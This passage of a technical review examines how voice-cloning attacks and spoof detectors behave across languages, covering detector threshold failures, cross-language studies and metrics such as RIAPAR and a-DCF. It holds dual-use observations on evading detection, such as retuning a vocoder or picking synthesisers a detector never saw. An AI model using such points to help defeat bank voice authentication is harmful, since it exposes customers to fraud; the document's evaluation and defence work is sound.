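No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to pair victim enrolment in one language with attack audio in another. Hwang and colleagues' English-to-Chinese test used mostly English for both, and the TMall Genie test used Chinese for both.

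In QFA2SR, when the attackers' recordings of the victim differed from the enrolled ones, success fell by about 7 percentage points on Azure and iFlytek and by nearly 13 on TalentedSoft, although both sets were English readings by the same people. Attackers who need recordings of the victim would probably succeed even less often with recordings in a second language, since a person's similarity scores tend to fall when they switch languages. The further drop could be small on a verifier whose scores depend little on language, or large enough to defeat the attack at a strict threshold.

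## Spoof detectors tested across languages with one fixed threshold

Most of the attacks described so far had to pass only a speaker verifier. A bank can also run a spoof detector, which judges whether speech is real or synthetic, and accept only callers who pass both checks.

If 60% of attack recordings pass the verifier and 20% pass the detector, at most 20% pass both. The figure would be 12% if the two results were independent, but they may not be, because an alteration that raises the verifier's score might also leave traces that lower the detector's score. A tester therefore needs to run the same recordings through both systems instead of multiplying the two pass rates.

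A detector scores each recording on how much it resembles real speech and rejects anything below a threshold. Its EER is defined as it is for a verifier, with real speech in place of genuine trials and synthetic speech in place of impostors. As with a verifier, a threshold set in one language can be wrong for another. If speech in the new language scores lower overall, the detector will catch more synthetic speech but also reject more real customers. If it scores higher, more attacks will get through.

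### One threshold per detector for 66 languages

*When Spoof Detectors Travel*, by Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, is the broadest test of this problem. They used 24 open-source synthesisers to build LRLspoof, which contains 2,732 hours of synthetic speech in 66 languages. They class 45 languages as low-resource, meaning that Common Voice has less than 100 hours of scripted speech in the language. They count Australian English separately from English and do not include Mandarin.

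Borodin and colleagues tested 11 public detectors. They found each detector's equal error threshold on a pool of six existing benchmarks that contain both real and synthetic speech, then used that threshold for every language. The averages below give each language equal weight.

| Detector | EER on the pool | Synthetic speech rejected, all languages | Low-resource languages | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
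| aasist3 | 41.1% | 90.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| w2v2_300 | 33.0% | 80.5% | 83.9% | 62.3% |
| df_arena_1b | 37.0% | 71.1% | 73.6% | 87.1% |
| df_arena_500 | 33.4% | 63.5% | 67.3% | 40.0% |
| tcm_add | 6.0% (see below) | 45.9% | 51.3% | 12.9% |
| ssl_aasist | 17.4% | 45.6% | 50.1% | 10.6% |
| rescapsguard | 45.1% | 41.3% | 40.8% | 13.3% |
| sls | 16.3% | 36.0% | 39.7% | 11.3% |
| nes2net | 16.5% | 34.2% | 38.3% | 5.8% |
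| res2tcn | 38.8% | 33.1% | 37.4% | 0.8% |
| w2v2_1b | 24.9% | 26.8% | 30.3% | 7.9% |

The 6.0% for tcm_add is probably a misprint. The model's EERs on the six separate benchmarks are close to those of ssl_aasist, and the printed 5.983% could be 15.983% with its first digit missing.

The low rejection rates are real failures at the chosen thresholds. The detector sls rejected about 84% of synthetic speech in the pool but 36% in LRLspoof. The change of language cannot fully explain this drop, because sls rejected only 11% of the synthetic English. Nine of the 11 detectors rejected a smaller share of English than of the average language, although English is the most common language in public spoofing data. Synthesisers absent from the detectors' training data are a more likely explanation for the failures on English.

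### What the missing real speech could hide

The high rejection rates are harder to interpret because LRLspoof contains no real speech. A detector that rejected every recording would score 100%.

aasist3 has the best average, 90.4%, but its EER on the pool was 41.1%, not much better than guessing. At that threshold it rejected 41% of real speech and 59% of synthetic speech. The synthetic speech in LRLspoof may have been easier to recognise, or aasist3 may give low scores to most speech in these languages, whether real or synthetic.

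A rough calculation shows how much the second possibility would matter. If real and synthetic scores follow normal curves with the same spread, the average synthetic score on the pool was about 0.23 standard deviations below the threshold, and the average real score was the same distance above it. For aasist3 to reject 90.4% of synthetic speech, the average synthetic score must be about 1.30 standard deviations below the threshold, a drop of 1.08. If the average real score dropped by the same amount, aasist3 would reject about 80% of real speech. Without real recordings in these languages, nobody can tell whether this happens.

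A detector can fail this way even without a change of language. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested a detector of the same design as ssl_aasist, trained on the English benchmark ASVspoof 2019, where its EER was 0.21%. They then applied it with the same threshold to In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake English speech by public figures. The detector rejected 99.7% of the synthetic speech, but also 78.7% of the real speech. A test without real speech would have shown only the first figure. The EER on In-the-Wild was 11.2%, so a much better threshold existed, but finding it required labelled recordings from that collection.

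An operator moving into a new language may have plenty of recordings but no labels saying which are synthetic. Zhou and Wang tried seven ways of correcting the scores with unlabelled recordings. The best lowered the average of the two error rates on In-the-Wild from 39.5% to 24.4%. On a second collection, where 96% of the recordings were synthetic, the same correction made the detector accept every recording, because the method assumes a roughly even mix of real and synthetic recordings. A score normalisation method from speaker verification raised the EER on In-the-Wild from 11.2% to 60.2%. It compares each recording with similar ones, so it compared fakes mostly with other fakes and removed the difference the detector relied on.

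The lack of real speech also limits what LRLspoof can show about low-resource languages. In Borodin and colleagues' averages by language, ten of the 11 detectors rejected a larger share of the synthetic speech in low-resource languages than across all 66 languages, and the other, rescapsguard, fell only from 41.3% to 40.8%. When they pooled the recordings instead, all 11 rejected a larger share. These results mostly conflict with their statement that several detectors "degrade noticeably" on low-resource languages. But they don't show that the detectors work better in those languages, because the synthesisers available for them may be cruder, or the detectors may reject more real speech there too.

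Borodin and colleagues left out real speech because recordings from other collections would also differ from the synthetic ones in recording conditions, and a detector could seem to succeed by responding to those differences. They argue that a fair test needs real speech recorded under matching conditions. This is a good reason not to calculate an EER from mismatched collections, but ordinary recordings in each language would still have given a rough idea of how many real speakers the detectors reject at each threshold, which a bank would need to know before using it.

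### Changing the language but not the synthesiser

For 45 of the 66 languages, LRLspoof has speech from only one synthesiser, so a difference between two languages may really be a difference between synthesisers. Borodin and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of languages using the same detector and the same synthesiser. These are some of the largest gaps in the share of synthetic speech rejected:

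| Synthesiser | Languages | Detector | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper | Danish and Welsh | aasist3 | 99.51 |
| Parler-TTS | English and Polish | w2v2_300 | 94.46 |
| Silero | Moksha and Chechen | res2tcn | 88.01 |
| Indic-TTS | Hindi and Manipuri | tcm_add | 87.88 |
| MMS-TTS | Dutch and Bashkir | res2tcn | 77.50 |

In the first row, aasist3 rejected nearly all the Danish speech and almost none of the Welsh. Another detector, ssl_aasist, rejected 5% of the Danish and 92% of the Welsh. So neither set of recordings is harder to detect in general, and a bank could not predict from one detector's results which languages would be difficult for another.

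These comparisons do not fully isolate language. The synthesisers used their default voice for each language, so the Danish and Welsh recordings probably come from different voices built from different source recordings. A detector might respond to a voice's sound quality rather than its language. Testing several voices per language, or one synthetic voice speaking both, would help separate these effects.

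The sizes of the gaps are also uncertain. Danish and Welsh each have only one synthesiser, so their overall figures should give the same gaps as the controlled comparison. For aasist3 they nearly do, with a gap of 99.61 points overall and 99.51 in the controlled comparison. For ssl_aasist, the gap is 86.3 points overall but 69.4 in the controlled comparison, and the paper does not explain the difference. The paper also selects the most striking pairs, so typical gaps are probably smaller.

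### Tests with real speech in several languages

Liu, Kukanov and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure the effect of language, using real and synthetic speech, in *Towards Quantifying and Reducing Language Mismatch Effects in Cross-Lingual Speech Anti-Spoofing*. They trained seven detectors on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on WaveFake, which has English and Japanese speech. Adding the Japanese recordings to the English ones raised the EER by an average of 20% in relative terms, from about 37% to 44%.

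The detectors already performed poorly on WaveFake's English speech, so the worse results are measured against a weak baseline. The combined test also uses one threshold for both languages, so a simple shift in the Japanese scores could raise the EER even if the detectors separated real from synthetic Japanese well.

Liu and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect of language mismatch by generating English sentences with speech engines built for 78 other languages, to add a range of accents to the training data. On two new test sets covering ten languages, this lowered one detector's EER from 33.5% to 25.3% on one set and from 21.1% to 17.7% on the other. From improvements like these, they estimate that language mismatch worsens performance by more than 15%. This estimate is indirect, because they inferred it from how much a partial remedy helped.

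Another result in the same study suggests that language was a smaller problem than unfamiliar synthesisers. Adding a private collection to the original training data, instead of the accented speech, cut the two EERs much further, to 5.7% and 1.2%. Over 99.9% of the private recordings were in English, but their synthetic speech came from more than 70 systems. Training on more synthesisers apparently improved detection even in languages that were scarce in the training data. Some of those synthesisers may have resembled the ones in the test, which would exaggerate the benefit.

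Other studies disagree about how much language matters. In tests on *SpeechFake* (2025), a dataset covering 46 languages, detectors trained on English and Chinese did worse in other languages, especially French and Hindi, even though the same synthesisers produced the fake speech for training and testing. Prior training on multilingual speech reduced the gap. *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024) reports that large pretrained speech models, adapted to spoof detection using only English, worked well across 38 languages. It concludes that the realism of the synthetic speech matters more than its language.

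Distance between languages may partly explain why these results differ. In *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Um and Kim (2026) trained and tested a simple classifier on top of each of six pretrained speech networks, using real and synthetic speech in Hindi, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay. When the classifier on the multilingual network XLS-R was trained on one language, its average EER was 3.3% on another language from the same region (South or Southeast Asia) and 11.7% on a language from the other region. For all six networks, the EER tended to rise with the distance between languages, which was measured with a separate language-recognition model.

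Kim and colleagues then estimated which part of each recording's representation could be predicted from its language, and subtracted it. For classifiers trained on one language, this lowered the average EER across the six networks from 14.7% to 12.4%. It also brought the average representations of real speech in different languages 44% to 70% closer together. The networks had therefore represented real speech quite differently in different languages, which is a plausible reason for a detector's scores to shift. But each EER in this study uses a threshold found on the test speech, so the results don't show what would happen with a threshold fixed in the training language.

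### A detector trained on Mandarin and tested on English

Hong and colleagues' study of voice authentication includes the most relevant test of transfer from Chinese to English. They attacked a speaker verifier with cloned Mandarin voices and also trained a spoof detector on real and cloned speech from 30 of the same 50 Mandarin speakers. The clones came from three systems, GPT-SoVITS, Bert-VITS2 and RVC. They used another ten speakers for development and the last ten for testing, then tested the detector on other datasets without retraining it.

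| Test speech | Language | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Ten new speakers, same three cloning systems | Mandarin | 0.83% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone transmission | English | 3.48% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed audio | English | 4.59% |
| Eight new synthesisers | Not stated | 24.84% |

The detector transferred to English surprisingly well, given that the synthesisers and recording conditions changed too. But it is built on XLS-R, which had already been trained on 436,000 hours of multilingual speech, including English. Only the detector's later training to tell real speech from synthetic was entirely in Mandarin. Hong and colleagues credit XLS-R for the good transfer, which is plausible, but their English tests did not include a detector without multilingual pretraining.

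The eight new synthesisers caused far more errors than the English benchmarks did. This test had only 326 recordings, and its EER corresponds to rejecting 39 of the 157 real ones. Most of the synthetic speech came from closed systems or public demonstrations. The demonstrations for these systems are mainly in English, so the language may have changed too, but the low EERs on the English ASVspoof benchmarks make it unlikely that language was the main cause. Background noise also raised the EER more than the switch to English did. When Hong and colleagues added it to the Mandarin test, the EER of a detector trained only on clean speech rose to 16.24%.

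In the same study, many of the clones passed the verifier, but less than 1% of clones from the same three systems passed the detector at its equal error threshold, so hardly any could have passed both. About a quarter of the synthetic speech from the eight unfamiliar synthesisers passed the detector, so attackers who know which systems a detector was trained on could choose another.

Each of the four EERs uses a threshold fitted to its own test set, so they do not show how well the detector would work on English speech at the threshold fitted to Mandarin.

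The evidence is weaker for Mandarin speech tested on detectors developed elsewhere. One of the six benchmarks Borodin and colleagues used for calibration, ADD2022, is in Mandarin, and nine of the 11 detectors had their highest EER on it. The detector sls had an EER of 34.0% on ADD2022 and between 4.2% and 23.8% on the other five. The competition that produced ADD2022 also used noisy recordings and partly fake ones, so the higher error rates may have little to do with Mandarin.

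### A detector tested on the attack audio

Hwang and colleagues ran a small test of whether a detector would catch the voices their attack generates. Like Zhou and Wang, they used an SSL-AASIST detector trained on ASVspoof 2019. They took its threshold from published results on the deepfake part of ASVspoof 2021, where the detector had an EER of 2.85%.

| Recordings | Accepted as real | Rejected as synthetic |
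|---|---|---|
| Real speech from the VoxCeleb test set | 91.95% | 8.05% |
| Speech from the original YourTTS synthesiser | 44.10% | 55.90% |
| Speech from the attack's generator | 87.45% | 12.55% |

The detector rejected the attack audio only slightly more often than real speech. Because the test included real speech, its results also allow a rough estimate of whether another threshold would help. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, the equal error rate (EER) would be about 22% for the original YourTTS speech and 45% for the attack audio. A threshold strict enough to stop most of the attack audio would therefore also reject a large share of real speech.

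The test did not combine the detector with a verifier. In the English-to-Chinese experiment, 60.24% of attacks passed the verifier at the lower threshold. If the detector accepted 87.45% of all the attacks in that experiment, between 47.7% and 60.2% would pass both checks, depending on how many of the same recordings passed each one.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attack audio escaped detection because they had retuned the vocoder, the part of the synthesiser that produces the final sound. Detectors often learn the traces that common vocoders leave, and retuning may have changed or removed those traces. They don't report a comparison with a generator that used the original vocoder but was otherwise trained the same way, which would test this explanation.

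They call the experiment a lightweight probe, and it covers only one detector. That detector was trained on synthetic speech from 2019 or earlier, before YourTTS existed, and it also missed 44% of ordinary YourTTS speech. A detector trained on more recent and more varied synthesisers might do much better, particularly if its training data included examples from the attack's own generator. The tested detector's training speech was in English, as was nearly all the test audio. A Chinese bank would be more likely to use a detector trained on Mandarin, like the one Hong and colleagues built, and nobody has published a test of this attack against one.

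## How to set thresholds and report a cross-language attack test

The attack results so far are hard to compare because researchers set their thresholds in different ways, often fitting them to the test recordings. A tester can avoid much of this confusion by deciding beforehand what question they want to use the threshold to answer.

### Four ways to choose a threshold

The table extends the earlier invented example of a Chinese-trained verifier. In that example, ordinary impostors score an average of 0.10 in Chinese and 0.25 in English, and attacks on English-speaking victims score an average of 0.45. Each threshold accepts 1% of the impostors used to set it.

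| Speech used to set the threshold | Threshold | Chinese impostors accepted | English impostors accepted | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own language (Chinese) | 0.333 | 1% | 20% | 88% |
| The attack's language (English) | 0.483 | 0.007% | 1% | 37% |
| Expected users (90% Chinese, 10% English) | 0.389 | 0.2% | 8.3% | 73% |
| Each language separately | 0.333 and 0.483 | 1% | 1% | 37% |

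Calibrating the threshold on the target's own language shows what would happen at a bank that tunes its verifier to its usual customers. The tester needs Chinese recordings made over the bank's phone line or app. If the threshold also depends on genuine trials, the tester needs several recordings from each person. But the 88% includes the advantage that any English-speaking stranger has.

A tester can set the threshold on the attack's language to find out whether the attack works better than an ordinary impostor who speaks that language. This requires recordings of many English speakers, but none from the bank's Chinese customers. The 37% figure would mislead a bank that never uses this threshold.

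A test mixture that matches the expected users shows how a single threshold would perform across the whole customer base. The bank has to know how many customers speak each language and how often they switch, and it has to recalibrate when this changes. The average can hide poor protection for a minority. In the example, the overall false acceptance rate is 1%, but the rate for English speakers is about 40 times the rate for Chinese speakers. A public dataset is a poor substitute for the real mixture. According to Hosseini-Kivanani, English makes up about 23% of the recordings in TidyVoice's development set, while Hausa, Yoruba and Upper Sorbian have fewer than 100 recordings each.

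Separate thresholds at a fixed false acceptance rate give speakers of every language the same protection against ordinary impostors. Setting them requires enough speech in each language, and the system must have a way to choose which threshold to apply. If it uses the language it detects in the call, an attacker who gets English speech classified as Chinese would face the lower threshold, and the attack's success rate would rise from 37% to 88%. Choosing the threshold by the customer's enrolment language would prevent this. Languages with equal false acceptance rates can still have different false rejection rates, so a tester should report both.

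### Correcting the scores instead

An operator can also keep one threshold and adjust the scores. Score normalisation compares both recordings in a trial with a cohort, which is a reference group of other speakers. The version that Hosseini-Kivanani used works out

normalised score = ½ · [(s − m₁) / d₁ + (s − m₂) / d₂]

where s is the raw score, m₁ and d₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the enrolment recording's highest cohort scores, and m₂ and d₂ are the same for the test recording. The cohort had 500 speakers from all 40 training languages.

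Suppose cohort scores average 0.25 for English recordings and 0.10 for Chinese ones, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. A raw score of 0.45 then becomes 2.0 for an English pair and 3.5 for a Chinese pair, so English speakers no longer benefit from their generally higher scores. This has the same effect as separate thresholds, but the system doesn't have to identify the language. The cohort must include suitable speakers, though. If they all spoke Chinese, English recordings might get low cohort scores, and normalisation could make the original problem worse.

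Hosseini-Kivanani's other correction removes language from the embeddings before scoring. The steps are:

1. Average each multilingual speaker's embeddings in each language.
2. Subtract one language's average from another's, which leaves mostly the effect of switching language, and scale each difference to length 1.
3. Find the directions in which these differences are largest.
4. Subtract the part of every embedding that lies along those directions, and rescale what remains to length 1.

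The method is called nuisance attribute projection. The embeddings had 256 dimensions, and removing 30 directions gave the lowest development EER. Removing 50 gave a slightly higher EER, probably because some of the extra directions also helped identify speakers.

The table combines these results with the official baseline's evaluation figures from Farhadipour and colleagues. Each cell gives the EER, followed by the minDCF where available.

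| Scoring | Development set | Main evaluation list | New languages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 2.97%, 0.82 | 9.06%, 0.65 | 11.59%, 0.60 |
| Normalised | 2.70%, 0.64 | 8.92% | not reported |
| Language directions removed, then normalised | 2.18%, 0.73 | 8.40%, 0.65 | 12.15%, 0.63 |

On the development set, removing the language directions lowered the EER by about a fifth but raised the minDCF from 0.64 to 0.73, so a system can have a better EER and perform worse at a strict threshold. The EER is set where many genuine and impostor scores overlap, whereas performance at a strict threshold depends on the few impostors with the highest scores. A correction can separate most pairs of strangers while pushing a few closer together. A bank that chose between these systems by EER would pick the one that does worse at the threshold it is more likely to use.

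The two corrections together lowered the EER by 27% on the development set, which Hosseini-Kivanani had also used to choose the directions, but by only 7% on the main evaluation list. On the list with only new languages, both the EER and the minDCF were worse than the baseline's. Hosseini-Kivanani concludes that the benefit carries over to unseen languages, but the comparison with the baseline supports this only for the main list. Directions learned from 40 languages may not describe the differences between other languages.

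Language-aware calibration takes a third approach. Thienpondt and colleagues fitted a formula that turns a raw score s into a calibrated one:

calibrated score = w · s + v · q + b

Here q is a language-recognition model's estimate of how different the languages of the two recordings are, and the fitting procedure sets w, v and b. The full version also includes the recordings' length. The formula raises the score when the languages differ, because people score lower when they switch language. The researchers also retrained the network on batches that paired recordings of the same person in two languages.

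Together, the two changes improved the minDCF on the 2021 VoxCeleb challenge's test set by 11.7%, from 0.1690 to 0.1492. The EER barely changed, falling from 2.78% to 2.72%. On the main VoxCeleb1 test, which has few cross-language trials, adding the language measure worsened the minDCF from 0.0377 to 0.0539. Thienpondt and colleagues attribute this to mistakes by the language-recognition model and consider the trade-off acceptable for most uses. It might not be acceptable for a bank whose customers rarely switch language.

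No published study appears to test whether any of these corrections reduces attack success. Language-aware calibration might even increase it. If the system accepts calibrated scores of at least T, the raw score only has to reach

(T − b − v · q) / w

so a larger language difference q lowers the raw score that a caller needs. An attacker who speaks a different language from the enrolment gets the same allowance as a genuine customer. That may do little harm with ordinary impostors, whose scores also tend to fall when the languages differ. But a generated voice might lose less than they do, and the allowance would then help it pass.

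### A test that separates transfer from the threshold

A better version of the English-to-Chinese experiment would change the five language settings one at a time.

| Setting to change | What to keep the same | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's training speech | Network design, number of speakers, genres | Whether the attacker needs speech in the target's language |
| Target's training speech | The same three things | Whether a verifier trained on another language is harder to attack |
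| Calibration speech | All the scores | The effect of the threshold alone |
| Enrolment speech | The victims, who must be bilingual | Whether the victim's enrolment language matters |
| Attack audio | The generator and the intended voice | Whether the language of the call matters |

Starting once with everything in English and once with everything in Chinese gives 12 combinations. Two of them change only the calibration speech, so the tester can reuse existing scores. The tester should then add the most realistic case, in which an attacker uses English tools and English audio against a Chinese bank. This case differs from the all-Chinese one in two settings, and their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

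For the fifth row, a tester should change the language of the words first and retrain the generator in a separate run.

As a same-language control, the tester should also attack English-trained verifiers whose training speech comes from a different collection than the surrogate's. In the FakeBob tests, that change alone stopped about a third of attacks. If switching collections within English lowers the success rate as much as switching to Chinese does, language is probably not the cause of the drop. The tester also needs several targets per language, because Hwang and colleagues found success rates from 17% to 60% among five English-trained systems at their strict thresholds.

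The tester should fix the thresholds before making any attack recordings, using speakers who appear nowhere else in the test. The tester should then measure the false acceptance and false rejection rates at those thresholds on a different group of ordinary speakers. Each attack recording should also be scored against victims other than the one it targets.

The most useful graph of the results plots attack success against the false acceptance rate, with a point for every possible threshold. The ordinary impostors used to measure the false acceptance rate should match the attack's language and recording conditions. On the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, the attack succeeds no more often than a single attempt by an ordinary impostor.

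Changing the calibration speech only moves the result along the same curve, whereas a weaker attack lowers the curve. Suppose a different surrogate reduces the average attack score in the invented example from 0.45 to 0.35.

| Threshold | English impostors accepted | Original attack | Weaker attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 20% | 88% | 57% |
| 0.483 | 1% | 37% | 9% |

The fall from 88% to 37% comes entirely from the threshold, and the further fall to 9%, at the same false acceptance rate, comes entirely from the attack. A tester who changed the surrogate and the threshold together would see only a fall from 88% to 9% and could not tell how much each had contributed.

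The report should also give the false rejection rate at each marked threshold, because the graph doesn't show how many genuine customers the system rejects. If the attacker requests scores, the report should include the number of requests and whether any of the recordings used to collect those scores passed.

### Counting victims as well as recordings

The three probable successes at the strict threshold of the English-to-Chinese test show how the uncertainty depends on what a tester counts.

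| What is counted | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings, treated as independent | 3 of 4,708 (0.06%) | 0.01% to 0.19% |
| Victims attacked successfully, if all three successes were against one person | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 0.06% to 13.2% |
| Victims attacked successfully, if they were against three people | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 1.6% to 20.4% |

The first row gives the chance that one recording passes. The other two rows give the share of people against whom at least one of about 118 recordings passes, which may matter more to a bank. Even if no attack had succeeded, the upper limit for the share of vulnerable people would have been almost 9%. More recordings of the same 40 people would do little to lower that limit, because the main uncertainty is how well those 40 represent everyone else.

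A tester can also calculate an interval for the success rate per recording that accounts for several recordings coming from the same speaker. The usual method is to draw 40 speakers at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, recalculate the rate from all their recordings, and repeat this thousands of times to get a range of plausible rates. If all three successes were against one person, about 36% of the draws would leave that person out and give a rate of zero. The interval would then run from 0% to about 0.19%, so the lower limit of 0.01% in the table depends on treating the recordings as independent. Even this method is rough with so few successes, and the tester should also publish the number of successes for each victim.

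### What the standards and metrics require

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing and reporting how well biometric systems withstand attacks made at the sensor, such as a recording played into a microphone. The second edition, ISO/IEC (2023), warns that error rates from different laboratories may not be comparable, and that their uncertainty depends on the number of individuals as well as the number of fakes.

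The detailed requirements also appear in the Czech edition of the standard, ISO/IEC (2024). A test of impostor attacks on a complete verification system must report the attack success rate for each type of attack, which the standard calls the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR). It must also report the false acceptance and false rejection rates, and a measure introduced in 2023, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR):

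RIAPAR = IAPAR + FRR

In the standard's example of the new measure, one threshold blocks every attack but rejects 65% of genuine trials. A better threshold rejects only 1% of genuine trials but accepts 41% of attacks. The RIAPAR is 65% at the first threshold and 42% at the second.

The strict threshold in the English-to-Chinese test resembles the first case. Its RIAPAR is 60.3%, compared with 68.0% at the equal error threshold, although attack success differs by a factor of a thousand. RIAPAR is useful for detecting thresholds that stop attacks by rejecting nearly everyone. But it gives equal weight to rejected customers and successful attackers, and it leaves out ordinary impostors.

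Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed a measure that lets the tester choose the weights. The architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF) adds a term for attacks to the standard detection cost:

C_miss · P_target · FRR + C_fa · P_impostor · FAR + C_attack · P_attack · (attack success rate)

The three probabilities are the expected shares of genuine, ordinary impostor and attack trials, and they add up to 1. The tester normalises the total as for the standard cost. The measure works for any system that produces one final score, whether or not it includes a spoof detector. According to *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024), one of the two main tracks of ASVspoof 5, a competition on detecting fake speech, used this measure as its primary metric. The paper also describes training systems to minimise it directly.

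In one of their settings, Shim and colleagues assume 94% genuine trials, 1% ordinary impostors and 5% attacks, and give each false acceptance ten times the weight of a false rejection. The table shows the English-to-Chinese test under this setting, and then with the weight of a false acceptance raised to 100.

| Measure | Equal error threshold | minDCF threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 60.24% | 0.06% |
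| False rejection rate | 7.73% | 60.26% |
| RIAPAR | 68.0% | 60.3% |
| a-DCF, false acceptance costs 10 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| a-DCF, false acceptance costs 100 | 3.36 | 0.61 |

The lenient threshold is better at the lower cost, but at the higher cost the strict one is better, and the lenient one has over three times the cost of rejecting every caller. A report that gives an a-DCF figure therefore needs to state the costs and probabilities used to calculate it.

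Shim and colleagues report the minimum a-DCF over all thresholds, but they note that a real operator has to set the threshold before seeing the test data. A cross-language test should report both the a-DCF at a threshold fixed beforehand and the minimum, to show how much poor calibration raises the a-DCF. Shim and colleagues also advise against a popular version of the EER that pools ordinary impostors with attacks, because it changes with the number of each in the test set. Pooling languages causes a similar problem, because the result depends on how many trials each language contributes.

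Neither ISO/IEC 30107-3 nor the a-DCF has a specific rule about language. The standard does require genuine test subjects who represent the intended users, so a test for a Chinese bank would need Chinese-speaking customers. Testers can calculate the a-DCF separately for each combination of languages, but its definition doesn't require this.

The ISO standard also leaves out attacks that feed a digital file directly into the system, which is the method most of the laboratory tests described earlier used. ISO/IEC has a separate project on such injection attacks, and voting on the proposal closed in December 2024. Researchers can still use the 30107-3 measures for these tests, but should not claim to conform to the standard.

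### When there is no labelled speech in a language

The main objection to this is that many operators lack labelled speech in every language. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* makes this argument for a single threshold, and the same difficulty applies to verifiers. A common guideline, the Rule of 30, is to observe at least 30 errors before relying on an error rate. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, that means 30,000 impostor trials in each language.

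Collecting that many impostor trials is easier than it sounds, because any two recordings of different people make one. About 250 speakers with one recording each give more than 30,000 pairs, though the pairs are not independent because each speaker appears in many of them. A bank could pair recordings from different customers' accounts and use a language-recognition model to sort them by language. A few pairs would come from one person with two accounts. These could distort a very strict threshold, so someone should check the highest-scoring pairs by hand.

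Estimating the false rejection rate is harder because it requires at least two recordings from each person. If customers switch languages, some of the people recorded must also switch between recordings. A bank with only one recording per customer can choose a threshold by its false acceptance rate, but it won't know how many genuine customers it would reject at that threshold.

Score normalisation can help without language labels if the cohort includes suitable speakers. Using unlabelled recordings to correct spoof detectors is riskier, as Zhou and Wang's tests showed.

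If a language has no usable recordings for setting a threshold, a tester can run the attack at the lowest and highest thresholds found for other languages. At any threshold in between, the success rate for the same attack recordings will fall between the two results. This range may be wide, and the language's proper threshold could lie outside the two tested, but the range would be more informative than a single success rate at an arbitrary threshold.

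Testers can also publish the score of every trial, with the speaker and language of each recording. An operator who later collects speech in the missing language could then set a threshold for the same verifier and calculate the attack's success rate without repeating the attack.
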